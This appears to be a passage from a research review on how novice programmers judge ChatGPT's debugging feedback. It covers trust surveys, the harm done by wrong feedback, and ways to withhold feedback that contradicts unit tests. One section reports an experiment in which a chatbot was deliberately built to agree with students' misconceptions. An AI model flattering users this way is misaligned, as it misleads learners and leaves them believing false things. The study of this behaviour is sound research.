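| Comment | Predicted output for AAABB | Predicted output for AB |
|---|---|---|
| The program counts the first character twice | A4B2 | A2B1 |
| The loop stops before the last character | A3 | nothing |
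| The program never writes the last run | A3 | A1 |
| **What the program actually returns** | **A3** | **A1** |

AAABB rules out the first comment but fits the other two. AB rules out the first two because its last character starts a new run, so a loop that stopped early would miss the change.

### When running the code misleads

The check fails if the student expects the wrong output. For example, a student who thinks the exercise asks for the total number of each letter may reject good advice because the correctly repaired program will not give those totals. This is a serious limitation for novices, who often got expected outputs wrong in the Northeastern University experiment. Asking an LLM for the expected output is also risky, since about a third of the AI-written test cases that Heickal and Lan checked were invalid.

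A fix can also work although its explanation is false. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly claims that the loop stops before the last character, and suggests adding a spare character at the start of the function so that the loop will reach the real last one:

```python
text += "#"
```

Adding `#` after the final B makes the program correctly output A3B2 for AAABB, but the explanation that the loop missed the last character is wrong. The original loop already reached it. The fix works because the `#` differs from the final B, which makes the program write the last run. A student who tests only the fix will probably believe the explanation too. Running the original program on AB would have shown that the explanation was wrong, because the program outputs A1 only after reaching the B.

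Too few tests can make a bad fix look good. Here is another line that ChatGPT might suggest adding after the loop:

```python
result += text[-1] + str(text.count(text[-1]))
```

This gives the right answer for AAABB, but `text.count` counts every occurrence of a letter in the whole string, so ABA gives A1B1A2 instead of A1B1A1. One wrong output is enough to reject a fix, but a correct output only makes it more likely that the fix works. Similarly, when ChatGPT reports a bug in a program that seems fine, a few correct outputs can't rule the bug out, so the student should ask for an input that triggers it and work out the expected output independently.

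A second bug can hide the effect of a correct fix. Suppose the student also forgot the line that resets `count` to 1 after each run. ChatGPT correctly advises adding the last run after the loop, and the output for AAABB changes from A3 to A3B4. The program still fails the test, so the student may conclude that the advice was wrong. But the missing run now appears, as ChatGPT predicted. Comparing the new output with that prediction, as well as with the right answer, would show that the advice had worked and that another bug remained.

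Students may also fail to test the advice they received, like the Hamburg student who copied only part of the solution. Some comments are about things that the output does not show. One Barcelona exam problem was to count the ones in a sorted list of zeros and ones, and the function had to use the list's order to run faster. A program that checks every number returns the right count, so a student who looks only at the output could wrongly reject a comment saying that the program does not meet the requirements.

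## Trust, confidence and how well they follow the truth

Students can't carefully check every comment, so their judgements depend heavily on how far they trust the source. Ideally, they would trust an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, and be more confident in a system's correct comments than in its incorrect ones. Most studies of students' trust can't show whether this happens, because the researchers didn't establish which comments were correct.

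### Surveys of trust in 2023 and 2025

*Trust in Generative AI among Students* (Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 253 students at the University of Houston in the US and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. Students rated their agreement with six statements, such as "Overall, I trust the AI system I use", from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.07, just above neutral. About 47% of students expressed trust, 36% were neutral and 16% expressed distrust.

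Of the 216 students who had used AI tools, 45 agreed that they believed the output even when they weren't certain it was correct, and 103 disagreed. Students' behaviour may differ from what they report. In the Florida experiment, a different group of students followed 86% of a chatbot's wrong recommendations.

At Houston, students in the second programming course trusted AI more (3.23) than those in an operating systems course (2.95), which students usually take at least a year later. The more advanced students may have learned caution from experience, or they may have asked harder questions and got worse answers. Across both universities, though, Amoozadeh and colleagues found no correlation between trust and years of programming experience.

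*Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey in autumn 2025 at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Trust averaged 3.11 among the 198 students who had used AI, almost the same as in the earlier survey, although LLMs had become far better at programming since 2023. Trust may not follow accuracy very closely, but these students came from different countries and courses, and they may have been giving AI harder work. The scale also doesn't measure how often students expect the AI to be right, so their answers can't be compared with its real accuracy.

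Trust also differed between groups that used much the same tools. Nearly everyone in the survey used ChatGPT, but Saudi women's trust averaged 2.54 and Saudi men's 3.42. The women reported more trouble with English, so they may have received less useful answers. Alkhamees and colleagues suspect that separate classes for men and women also play a part, though a comparison of three countries can't establish that.

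Students who trusted AI more were more likely to agree that it helped them complete programming tasks (a correlation of 0.54). Finishing a task is some evidence that the AI's help was good, but weaker evidence that its explanation was true.

### An hour and ten days with GitHub Copilot

A single survey can't show how trust changes over time. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 students at the University of California San Diego as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions inside a code editor. The students were taking an advanced software engineering course, so they were not novices, although about half had never used Copilot.

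The students filled in the six-statement questionnaire at the start of an 80-minute class. The instructor then explained roughly how language models produce text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. After trying a small task themselves, the students answered the questionnaire again. Over the next ten days, each used Copilot to add a feature to the roughly 23,500 lines of code in IDLE, the simple code editor that comes with Python. They then answered the questionnaire a third time. In the second and third surveys, they also said whether their trust had changed since the start of that stage.

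| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the class | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

The project lowered trust more often than the class did, and the difference between the two stages was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the class, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

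After the class, nine of the 12 students whose trust had fallen mentioned Copilot's incorrect code. About nine of the 35 whose trust had risen also mentioned it, so students who saw incorrect code did not always lose trust. Others whose trust had risen said they had discovered useful features or seen Copilot use the surrounding program as context.

The project gave students harder work and clearer reasons to change their trust in Copilot. Of those whose trust rose, 57% cited correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% cited incorrect code. More than a third of all the students said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do the parts it could not. One student had given it the entire code base, but it still couldn't identify the right file to change, and the student said, "I had to go and find it myself".

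This is roughly what we would expect if trust followed accuracy. However, Shah and colleagues did not record how often Copilot was right for each student. Two students could have received equally bad code, and the one who noticed the errors would have lost trust while the other gained it. These students were fairly experienced. Novices miss more errors, so they would base their trust on a less reliable record of how often the tool was right.

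On the questionnaire, students agreed much more strongly after the class that they understood Copilot well enough to know what it would do next time (from 2.59 to 3.58). Their agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" did not change significantly at either stage. The class may have made Copilot feel more predictable without helping students predict its mistakes, but the researchers didn't test whether it did. They also note that students may have taken the instructor's demonstration as an endorsement. They planned to repeat the study with 200 students the following winter, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust*.

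### 962 outputs and five major errors

In *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept journals of their work with AI for ten weeks. They recorded each prompt and response, rated the response as perfect, slightly flawed or containing major errors, and rated their confidence in judging its accuracy from 1 to 5. The course involved little conventional programming, so students often used AI for things like requirements and designs, and the ratings are not specific to debugging feedback.

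Students rated 790 of the 962 outputs (82%) as perfect, 167 (17%) as slightly flawed, and five (0.5%) as having major errors.

Nobody independently checked the outputs, so these ratings measure students' trust in the AI rather than its accuracy. If 82% of the outputs were perfect, students could have rated 82% as perfect by judging every output correctly. They would have reached the same figure if only 60% were perfect and they rated 95% of the perfect outputs and 63% of the flawed ones as perfect.

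Students also had a small incentive to choose "perfect", because any other rating required them to describe what they had done about the problem. Most of the problems they reported were about how well the output suited the project, for example that it was too generic. Only 29 reports, covering 3% of all outputs, involved something the student considered incorrect.

Students were less confident about outputs in which they saw minor flaws than about outputs they rated perfect. The average difference within the same student was 0.43 points, although only 25 students had used both ratings. This difference is not evidence of calibration, because the student supplied both the confidence and the verdict. A student would probably have been as confident about a wrong output that looked perfect as about a correct one. Kaufman and Murali, who knew which of their assertions were correct, found that programmers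 were about equally confident on correct and incorrect ones.

### Two chatbots with similar ratings

Bo and colleagues' experiment with an agreeable and a corrective chatbot better tests whether trust follows accuracy, because the researchers knew which advice was unhelpful. The participants were novices at machine learning, not necessarily at programming. Their programs ran without crashing but trained poor models.

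Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and worked in two steps. First, an LLM with access to the planted errors read the student's message and listed what the student seemed to believe, including any misconceptions. A second LLM then used this list to write the reply. Only the agreeable chatbot's second LLM had instructions to support the student's beliefs.

The researchers tested this design on 80 questions that contained a misconception. An LLM judge found the corrective chatbot's answer more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the agreeable one's in 23%. On 80 open questions, the judge found no significant difference in accuracy. The two chatbots did about equally well on a general computer science test, so the agreeable one was not simply a weaker model.

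Each student used one chatbot per program for 10 to 15 minutes. Before and after, they rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers counted confidence in a correct belief as positive and confidence in a mistaken one as negative. For instance, a student who rated a false statement 60 scored −60 on it.

Average scores improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the agreeable one, both overall and for beliefs that had been wrong at the start. However, when the researchers ignored confidence, the choice of chatbot did not significantly affect how many of a student's beliefs were correct. The corrective chatbot seems mainly to have made students surer of what was true and less sure of what was false. The agreeable chatbot harmed the scores of frequent LLM users less, but the study had only 24 participants, so this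 comparison involves very few people.

Students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often. Because they also relied on both to a similar extent, they spent nearly half their time with the agreeable one on unhelpful advice and barely improved their models. If their reliance had followed the quality of the advice, they would have relied on the agreeable chatbot much less.

Students' opinions of the chatbots hardly followed the truth. Their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability, and of how much they enjoyed using them, did not differ significantly, though with so few students the study could have missed a modest difference. Students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, how much the model had improved and how engaged they had felt. Those three results are shaky, because none would remain significant after a standard correction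 for comparing eight ratings.

Of the 17 students (71%) who missed the agreeableness, 12 detected no difference at all and five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Bo and colleagues sometimes describe all 17 as having detected no difference.

The students could display their model's scores whenever they liked, but the poor results didn't damage their opinion of the agreeable chatbot. One reason may be that the scores were hard to interpret. The program reported several measures, and the researchers deliberately did not say which one to improve or how high it could get. Some students also blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open questions. A beginner who follows ChatGPT's advice and finds that their program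 still fails could easily reason the same way. The students also had only fifteen minutes with the chatbot, and they might have noticed more over a whole course.

Several participants were wary of agreeable chatbots in everyday life. One was skeptical of their agreement and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Another expected a chatbot to correct any mistake they made, but ended up following the agreeable chatbot's unhelpful advice.

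### Whether people can see the errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people received advice from an LLM and could change their answers. The experiments were not on students' code. Without being told which answers were right, participants were as likely to be persuaded by an LLM that had been wrong in the last four rounds as by one that had been right.

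Finding out the right answers reduced people's reliance on a consistently unhelpful LLM, but reliance fell to about the level of chance only when they had also been very confident in their own answer. When people did not find out the right answers, the LLM changed their minds in 89% of the final rounds that they had started with low confidence, and in 44% of those that they had started with high confidence. A novice who asks ChatGPT about a bug is likely to start with low confidence.

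Unit tests quickly show whether a fix worked, so a student's trust in ChatGPT's fixes could become fairly accurate. But a working fix can come with a false explanation, so the same tests could also lead the student to trust the explanations too much.

Even with a rigorous automatic check available, students can differ in whether they trust ChatGPT. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that a program meets its specification. Seven trusted ChatGPT and seven did not. Two of those who trusted it explained that they could check its suggestions with Dafny. Another was uncomfortable with the language and felt there was no choice: "I have to trust". The study also suggests that students may distrust correct code if they don't fully understand it.

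The evidence that students who distrust AI check it more is weak. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of everyday chatbot users, found essentially no correlation between trust and checking (r = 0.01, 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). This rules out a strong tendency for checking to fall steadily as trust rises. But people reported their own checking, which may differ from what they do.

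Students may also rely on an AI even when they trust other sources more. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had eight students compare right and wrong explanations from humans and an AI. They trusted the human experts more but relied more on the AI, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. Some had avoided the experts for fear of being judged. The sample is tiny, but students in larger studies gave similar reasons for preferring AI help.

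In the Florida pilot with 50 students, Pitts and colleagues linked trust in the chatbot and satisfaction with it to over-reliance on its wrong advice. Students who relied on it more appropriately tended to have more confidence in their own programming (a correlation of 0.33) and to enjoy thinking hard (0.37). These links may not hold up, since the pilot also linked programming knowledge to appropriate reliance, and the larger experiment did not find that link.

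### When accepting everything beats judging

Once the LLM is accurate enough, accepting all its feedback works better than relying on the Barcelona students' judgement. The acceptance rates in Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez's study show how large this difference can be.

An LLM judge found that 2% of the debugging hints in Heickal and Lan's Python course were wrong, which is probably an underestimate. At that rate, 1,000 hints would include 980 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Students would accept 76.2% of the right hints, or 747, and 47.4% of the wrong ones, or about 9. The table shows the same calculation for an error rate of 40%, close to the 38% of verdicts that GPT-4 Turbo got wrong on the two hardest Barcelona problems.

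| Out of 1,000 hints | 2% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right hints accepted | 747 | 457 |
| Wrong hints accepted | 9 | 189 |
| Right hints rejected | 233 | 143 |
| Wrong hints rejected | 11 | 211 |
| **Share of accepted hints that are wrong** | **1%** | **29%** |
| **Share of rejected hints that were right** | **96%** | **40%** |
| **Accuracy of the students' judgements** | **76%** | **67%** |
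| **Accuracy of accepting everything** | **98%** | **60%** |

With the better system, almost all the hints students accept are right, but so are almost all the hints they reject. Students would be right 98% of the time if they accepted every hint, far more often than when they judge for themselves. A student who caught all 20 wrong hints in 1,000 would still do worse than that if they rejected more than 20 of the right ones. With the worse system, students do somewhat better by judging hints than by accepting them all, but nearly three in ten of the hints they accept are wrong.

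The calculation also suggests why trust might be only loosely related to accuracy. Students would accept about 76% of the hints from the better system and 65% from the worse one. If they base their trust on how many hints seem right to them, they would see a difference of 11 percentage points between the systems, although the real difference in accuracy is 38 points.

All of this assumes that the Barcelona acceptance rates, which come from only 11 students and four comments, are typical and don't change with the error rate. But students may stop looking for errors and accept more wrong hints if only one hint in 50 is wrong, or become suspicious and reject more correct hints if many are wrong. Wrong hints from a better system may also be harder to spot.

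The result for the better system depends heavily on how often students reject correct feedback. All five such rejections in Barcelona concerned the incomplete feedback on Run-length A. If those students meant only that something was missing, the group's judgement would be right 99% of the time when 2% of hints are wrong, slightly better than the 98% from accepting every hint.

The comparison also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. When 2% of hints are wrong, judging hints prevents about 11 wrong acceptances but causes 233 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong hint does at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. When 40% are wrong, judging prevents 211 wrong acceptances and causes 143 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile even if accepting a wrong hint is somewhat less harmful than rejecting a right one.

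22 times is a demanding standard for someone who only needs a working program, but it may be less far-fetched for a student. A student who rejects a correct hint loses time but may learn something by tracing the program. If they instead believe a wrong hint, such as that starting a counter at 1 counts the first character twice, they may carry that mistake into later programs.

Accepting every hint may be bad for learning even when the hints are right. A student who adds the missing line because ChatGPT suggested it has a working program, but may not know why the last run was missing. Tracing AAABB to check the hint would have shown them why, and given them practice for exams and other times when they have to find a bug alone. Learning to trace a program is much of the reason for a beginner to do the exercise, so checking can be worthwhile even when 98% of hints are right and it rarely changes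 the student's verdict.

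## What following wrong feedback does to learning

Believing the false comment about the counter can keep a student from fixing the current program. It can also harm a later skill, if they start the counter at 0 in next week's exercise, and their self-confidence, if the failed attempts convince them that they are bad at programming. These harms can occur separately. For example, a student who gives up on the exercise and forgets the comment has lost an evening without learning anything false.

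No published study appears to have tracked how students who received wrong ChatGPT feedback on their code did on a later test, although two classroom studies came close.

In Heickal and Lan's Python course, optional exercises between the weekly labs tested what students had learned in the previous lab, without AI feedback. These exercises could show whether students did worse after wrong hints than after right ones, but the researchers' LLM judge labelled very few hints incorrect, which leaves little to compare. The published analysis also covers only the problem on which students received the feedback. Pass rates on that problem were substantially lower when the test case was invalid than when it was valid. The invalid test case may not be the cause, because a hard problem makes both the LLM more likely to get the output wrong and the student more likely to fail.

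Mihaylova and colleagues looked at later work in a web development course, where students built a larger project in steps without LLM feedback. Students who had received LLM feedback earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve these steps. But students got feedback only after an incorrect submission, so those who received it were plausibly weaker. Students who received feedback at some point also differed from the rest on project steps they had begun before receiving any. The study also did not separate correct feedback from incorrect feedback.

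### A grader that marked wrong answers right

The nearest evidence on wrong feedback itself comes from a first programming course at the University of Illinois, where Li, Hsu and colleagues studied the mistakes of an automatic grader in 2021. The students were not debugging. They read a short piece of Python and explained in plain English what it did. An invented example:

```python
def f(x):
    r = 0
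    for n in x:
        if n < 0:
            r += 1
    return r
```

A good answer would be "It counts the negative numbers in the list x." A student who misreads `r += 1` might write "It adds up the negative numbers in the list x."

The course's grader marked each answer right or wrong with about 87% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from the teaching assistants' accuracy. Whatever the mark, it then showed some model answers and sometimes a diagram of the code, so students could compare their answer with a correct one.

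The researchers analysed 29 interviews and 36 online surveys. Interviewees answered eight questions and talked about the feedback, while survey participants answered six and could press a button to report a grading mistake. To get enough mistakes, the researchers always marked two of the questions right and two wrong, whatever the student had written.

Students then answered altered versions of the same questions without feedback and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Most alterations reversed an operator. In the example above, `<` would become `>`, and the function would count the positive numbers.

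The researchers could not randomly assign false approvals, because a mark of "right" is false only if the student writes a wrong answer. Instead, they used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened if the grader had marked the same answer wrong. The model adjusted for differences between students and questions, and for each student's confidence.

| Practice answer and mark | Chance of a correct later answer, interviews | Chance of a correct later answer, survey |
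|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong answer, marked right (false approval) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right answer, marked wrong (false alarm) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

False approvals significantly lowered the chance of a correct later answer in both settings, by more than half in the survey.

Students often repeated or added to their mistakes after feedback wrongly approved an earlier answer. Li, Hsu and colleagues report examining 91 wrong later answers that followed a false approval, although their table implies 83. In 60% of them, the student made the same mistake again or wrote an answer with more errors. In another 26%, the student improved the answer but did not fix everything. The remaining 14% would have been correct for the original question, perhaps because students had memorised a model answer or not noticed that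 the question had changed.

### From a false approval to a repeated mistake

Students who were told their answer was right tended to stop reading. Marking a wrong answer as right, rather than wrong, cut the time they spent on the feedback by about 20% in the interviews and 32% in the survey. Survey participants spent little time on the feedback in either case, with an estimated average of 4.8 seconds when a wrong answer was marked wrong and 1.4 seconds less when it was marked right. One interviewee, who usually skipped the model answers, said that without them the reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

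Reading for longer helped students notice the grader's mistake, but even when they spent the same time on the feedback, they were less likely to admit an error after a false approval. Many compared their answer with the model answers and called the two "similar". In the example above, "adds up the negative numbers" and "counts the negative numbers" differ only in the verb, and a student who already believes the answer is right has little reason to dwell on it.

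The two effects together made false approvals hard to detect. In the interviews, students recognised a wrong answer as wrong 73% of the time when the grader marked it wrong and 37% of the time when the grader marked it correct. In the survey, the rates were 75% and 20%.

The survey figures probably exaggerate the difference. Students could disagree with a mark only by pressing the report button, so someone who ignored the feedback would count as accepting every mark. That student would appear to judge every true mark correctly and every false mark wrongly. The researchers excluded 17 of the 36 participants from this analysis because those students admitted to noticing mistakes they had not reported. The interview figures are more reliable because the interviewers asked every student directly.

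Students who realised that the grader had approved a wrong answer had higher odds of answering the later version correctly than those who did not, by a factor of 2.7 in the interviews and 3.5 in the survey. Correctly marking an answer wrong also seems to have helped students who disagreed with the mark. Among students who still thought their wrong answer was right, those who had been marked wrong did better later than those whose answers had been approved.

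### False alarms and wording

False alarms had a less consistent effect. They made no significant difference in the interviews, but in the survey they reduced the chance of a correct later answer from 67.0% to 36.3%, a larger drop than false approvals caused. However, the survey estimate is based on only 19 false alarms.

The later mistakes were also less serious. After a false alarm, students gave 23 wrong answers to the altered questions, but in all but one they had understood the code. Many lost the mark because they had reworded their answer too vaguely. One interviewee concluded from a false alarm that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The course required students to name the input, so the student lost the next mark for leaving the phrase out.

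It is unclear why this happened mainly in the survey. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that having to explain their thinking protected interviewees. Interviewees might also have tried harder, as their sessions lasted 80 minutes on average, while the survey typically took 23. But students whose right answers were marked correctly did equally well later in both settings, which counts against a general difference in effort.

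Students who recognized a false alarm did not do detectably better later than those who believed it, so the harm did not appear to depend on believing the feedback.

### Stronger students missed more

Li, Hsu and colleagues expected weaker students to suffer more from the grader's mistakes, but found no evidence of this. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course detected about 18% of false approvals, while those who expected a B or C detected about 28%. The researchers suspect that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so believed the approval more readily. Stronger students were also somewhat worse at recognising false alarms, so a habit of assuming their own answers were wrong does not fully explain the weaker students' advantage.

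A false approval cut the stronger students' chance of a correct later answer from 45% to 19%, and the weaker students' from 24% to 11%. The drop in percentage points was twice as large for the stronger students, but both groups' chances fell by more than half. The comparison between the groups is rough because it sorts students by the grade they expected, and about two thirds expected an A.

Noticing an error doesn't help a student much if they can't understand the correction. One interviewee got every question wrong, agreed with the grader by default, and said of the model answers, "I guess I understand it a little bit, but not really."

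### A mark is not an explanation

The Illinois grader was a simple statistical model, not an LLM. It marked answers by the words and pairs of neighbouring words they contained, and it gave no reasons for its marks. Its false approvals resemble ChatGPT calling a faulty program correct, and its false alarms resemble ChatGPT reporting a bug in a program that works. Neither error quite matches the comment about the counter, because that comment gives a false reason.

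That difference could make ChatGPT's mistakes more harmful. A false approval usually leaves a misunderstanding in place, whereas a false explanation can add a new one. The Illinois students could also see correct model answers, which students using ChatGPT usually can't. On the other hand, students can run their code. If ChatGPT wrongly tells them it is correct, the next unit test may reveal the error, while a plain-English explanation has no output to check.

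False approvals have also become rare. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 9% of the failing programs in Barcelona, and the current models in Farrag's tests approved about 1% of the buggy ones. If each false approval did as much harm as those in the Illinois survey, then for every 1,000 faulty programs, students would get about 18 fewer later answers right with GPT-4 Turbo and about two fewer with the current models.

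### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

A chatbot that gives explanations is closer to ChatGPT than a grader is. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made errors the researchers had planted. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through an online lesson with practice problems. They had a textbook and could search the internet. They could also report a problem with any of the chatbot's answers by clicking a button below it, and they received a small bonus for doing so.

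On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works. When they encountered errors, their accuracy on the practice problems averaged 25% to 30%, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group that encountered none.

This difference is much larger than the one the Illinois grader caused. One likely reason is that the researchers designed each error to concern the topic participants were learning at that moment. An error in a side remark would presumably have done less damage. Participants also had the chatbot available while they practised, so the figures mostly describe harm to performance on the current task. The paper reports that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes, but practice scores alone can't show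 how long a false idea lasted.

Participants who checked only the answers that conflicted with their prior knowledge could easily miss errors on topics new to them. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. In a follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also mention mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

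Errors did not always do the most harm to the people who missed the most of them. Participants with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When participants encountered errors, practice scores fell further among women and among those who knew less statistics. Prior knowledge may help people recover from a false statement they never identify as false, for example by letting them solve the problem another way. The press release does not explain the difference between women and men.

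### Better homework and the same exam

Students can also do well on the current task and learn little from it. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave 318 university students a two-hour session on either Python or game theory. Two thirds could use GPT-4o while they studied and worked on an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam that followed. The Python students already knew another programming language, so they were not complete beginners.

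Of the 54 Python students with GPT-4o, 28 asked it for the final answers to at least three quarters of the problems without trying them first. They did clearly better on the assignment than students without GPT-4o, but not significantly better on the exam. Students who tried first, or who questioned the answers they got, tended to do better on the exam.

GPT-4o's answers to the Python problems were almost always right, so students who copied them mostly copied correct code. Copying faulty code would presumably have taught them no more, but the Python course can't show this. There were also too few wrong answers for the researchers to identify a group of students who corrected them.

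GPT-4o made more mistakes in game theory, where the researchers classified 24 of the 158 students with access as correcting its errors. These students tended to do well in the exam, but they probably understood the subject better to begin with, since the group included only students who reached a right answer after GPT-4o had given a wrong one. Their exam results therefore don't show that correcting errors taught them anything.

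Students also had help from GPT-4o with many of their corrections. On easy problems, most corrected answers matched a correct answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students seldom corrected an error without such help, and on hard problems they almost never did. One student also entered the right answer, then switched to a wrong one after receiving it from GPT-4o.

In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether students retain an LLM's answers. Master's students at a German university took the same multiple-choice test twice, and the researchers encouraged a one-hour break between attempts. One group saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, including some wrong ones, only on the first attempt.

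In a data visualisation course, the ten students in that group averaged 17.0 out of 20 with GPT-4o's answers and 16.7 without them. In a computer vision course, nine students averaged 27.6 out of 32 with the answers and 28.8 without them. The study found no conclusive effect in either course, which is unsurprising with such small groups. The scores also combine questions that GPT-4o got right with questions it got wrong, so losses from remembering its wrong answers could cancel out gains from remembering its correct ones.

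### Can a wrong answer teach something?

A wrong comment might even help a student who recognises that it is wrong, since refuting it requires thinking about how the program works. This idea draws on older research. According to *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), comparing incorrect methods with correct ones helps students learn because it draws their attention to what distinguishes the correct method.

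In a 2025 mathematics study, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups received LLM feedback on twelve problems. One group's messages had no errors, another's had errors in half, and the third's had errors in all of them. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

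The group whose feedback always contained errors and the group with fully accurate feedback both learned significantly more than the group with no feedback. The group with errors in half of its messages did not show a significant gain. Learners who received only erroneous feedback also spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

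This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the middle group, who should also have had some errors to learn from. Perhaps learners who see nothing but errors soon stop believing the feedback, while those who see a mixture keep relying on it. If so, the mixture is the more relevant case for ChatGPT, whose feedback is mostly right. The difference could also be due to chance, because with about 63 people in each group, one group can easily reach significance and another miss it without any real difference between them. A message with an error may still contain several useful steps. Because the questions before and after were identical, the gains may not carry over to new problems.

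Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising when it was wrong. The abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. It reports that the group that received only erroneous feedback rated it the most useful, but later states that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, also found that students could learn from an unreliable AI. Students in an introductory physics course took a test, and then one group discussed their wrong answers with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had warned them that it could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. A control group discussed the history of physics with it instead. Both groups had scored about 51% on the first test. On a second test, the students who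 had discussed their mistakes averaged 73.2% and the control group averaged 62.7%. An initial analysis suggested that the improvement did not depend on whether the chatbot had been correct.

The control group got no help with the physics, so the experiment shows that unreliable help was better than none, not that the errors were useful. The website also told students which of their answers were wrong. A student who then got a false explanation still knew that their answer was wrong, much like a programmer whose code has just failed a unit test. GPT-4o's 59% accuracy comes from answering the test questions by itself. In the conversations, it also had the student's explanation and an instruction to correct the misconception.

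In the Auckland course where Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs in AI-written code, students reported that the exercises helped them practise reading, reviewing and debugging code. Some said they had become more careful about checking AI output. But these students had a warning and a set of tests, and the researchers did not test them later to see whether they had improved.

Students may need to reach the right answer, not just notice an error, to learn from it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) examined mistakes made by students, not by an AI. Explaining each mistake, even in a personalised way, did not reliably work better than only showing the correct answer. Students learned more when an LLM tutor used questions to guide them to the correct answer, but they also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may explain part of the gain.

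The Illinois study tests more directly whether noticing an AI's error teaches students anything extra. Students who noticed that the AI grader had wrongly approved their answer did about as well on the later question as students who accepted a correct mark of "wrong". Noticing the mistake seems to have prevented the harm, but there was no sign of an additional benefit.

Even if noticing errors helped students learn, the benefit would have to be large to outweigh the harm on average, because students miss so many errors. At the 15% detection rate from the statistics lesson, noticing an error would have to help about 5.7 times as much as missing one hurts. At the 37% rate from the Illinois interviews, it would still have to help 1.7 times as much.

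### Losing confidence

In the statistics study, errors that learners did not detect also lowered their self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at a task. Learners who miss the chatbot's mistake see only their own wrong answer, so they may blame themselves rather than the chatbot. Some of the students who used the deliberately agreeable chatbot did this, blaming their poor results on the questions they had asked.

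False alarms can make students doubt good work. In the Illinois interviews, students judged their right answers to be right 98% of the time when the grader marked them right, but only 78% of the time when it marked them wrong. These figures measure confidence in a single answer, not in ability. However, a student who is repeatedly told that working programs are broken could well start to doubt both. False approvals might instead make students overconfident, and they might not realize it until the exam.

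If wrong feedback lowers students' confidence, it may also make them more likely to accept the next error. In the experiments with consistently wrong AI assistants, people who doubted their own answer were about twice as likely to change it as people who felt sure. Nobody appears to have followed novice programmers long enough to find out whether wrong feedback has this effect on them.

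## What helps students catch wrong feedback

The surest way to keep students from believing false comments is to withhold them. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez designed their prompt partly for this purpose. It requires ChatGPT to say whether the program is correct, and software can then check that answer against the unit tests.

### Withholding feedback that contradicts the tests

The worked examples in the prompt all use a fixed layout, which ChatGPT then follows. For the faulty run-length program, a reply containing the false comment about the counter might look like this:

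```
Brief Code Explanation
1. Sets count to 1.
2. Goes through the text from the second character.
3. Writes the old character and its count when the character changes.
Is the function correct according to the problem definition [YES/NO]? NO

Main Issues
- The counter starts at 1, so it counts the first character twice.

Corrected Version
(a complete new program)
```

The verdict is always YES or NO, so a short script can read it. The script also runs the tests on the student's program, which gives four possible combinations of verdict and test result. The counts below are for GPT-4 Turbo on the 514 exam solutions, calculated from the study's percentages.

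| | Verdict: correct | Verdict: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Program passes the tests** | 173: no bug to report | 103: false alarm, withhold |
| **Program fails the tests** | 21: false approval, withhold | 217: show the feedback |

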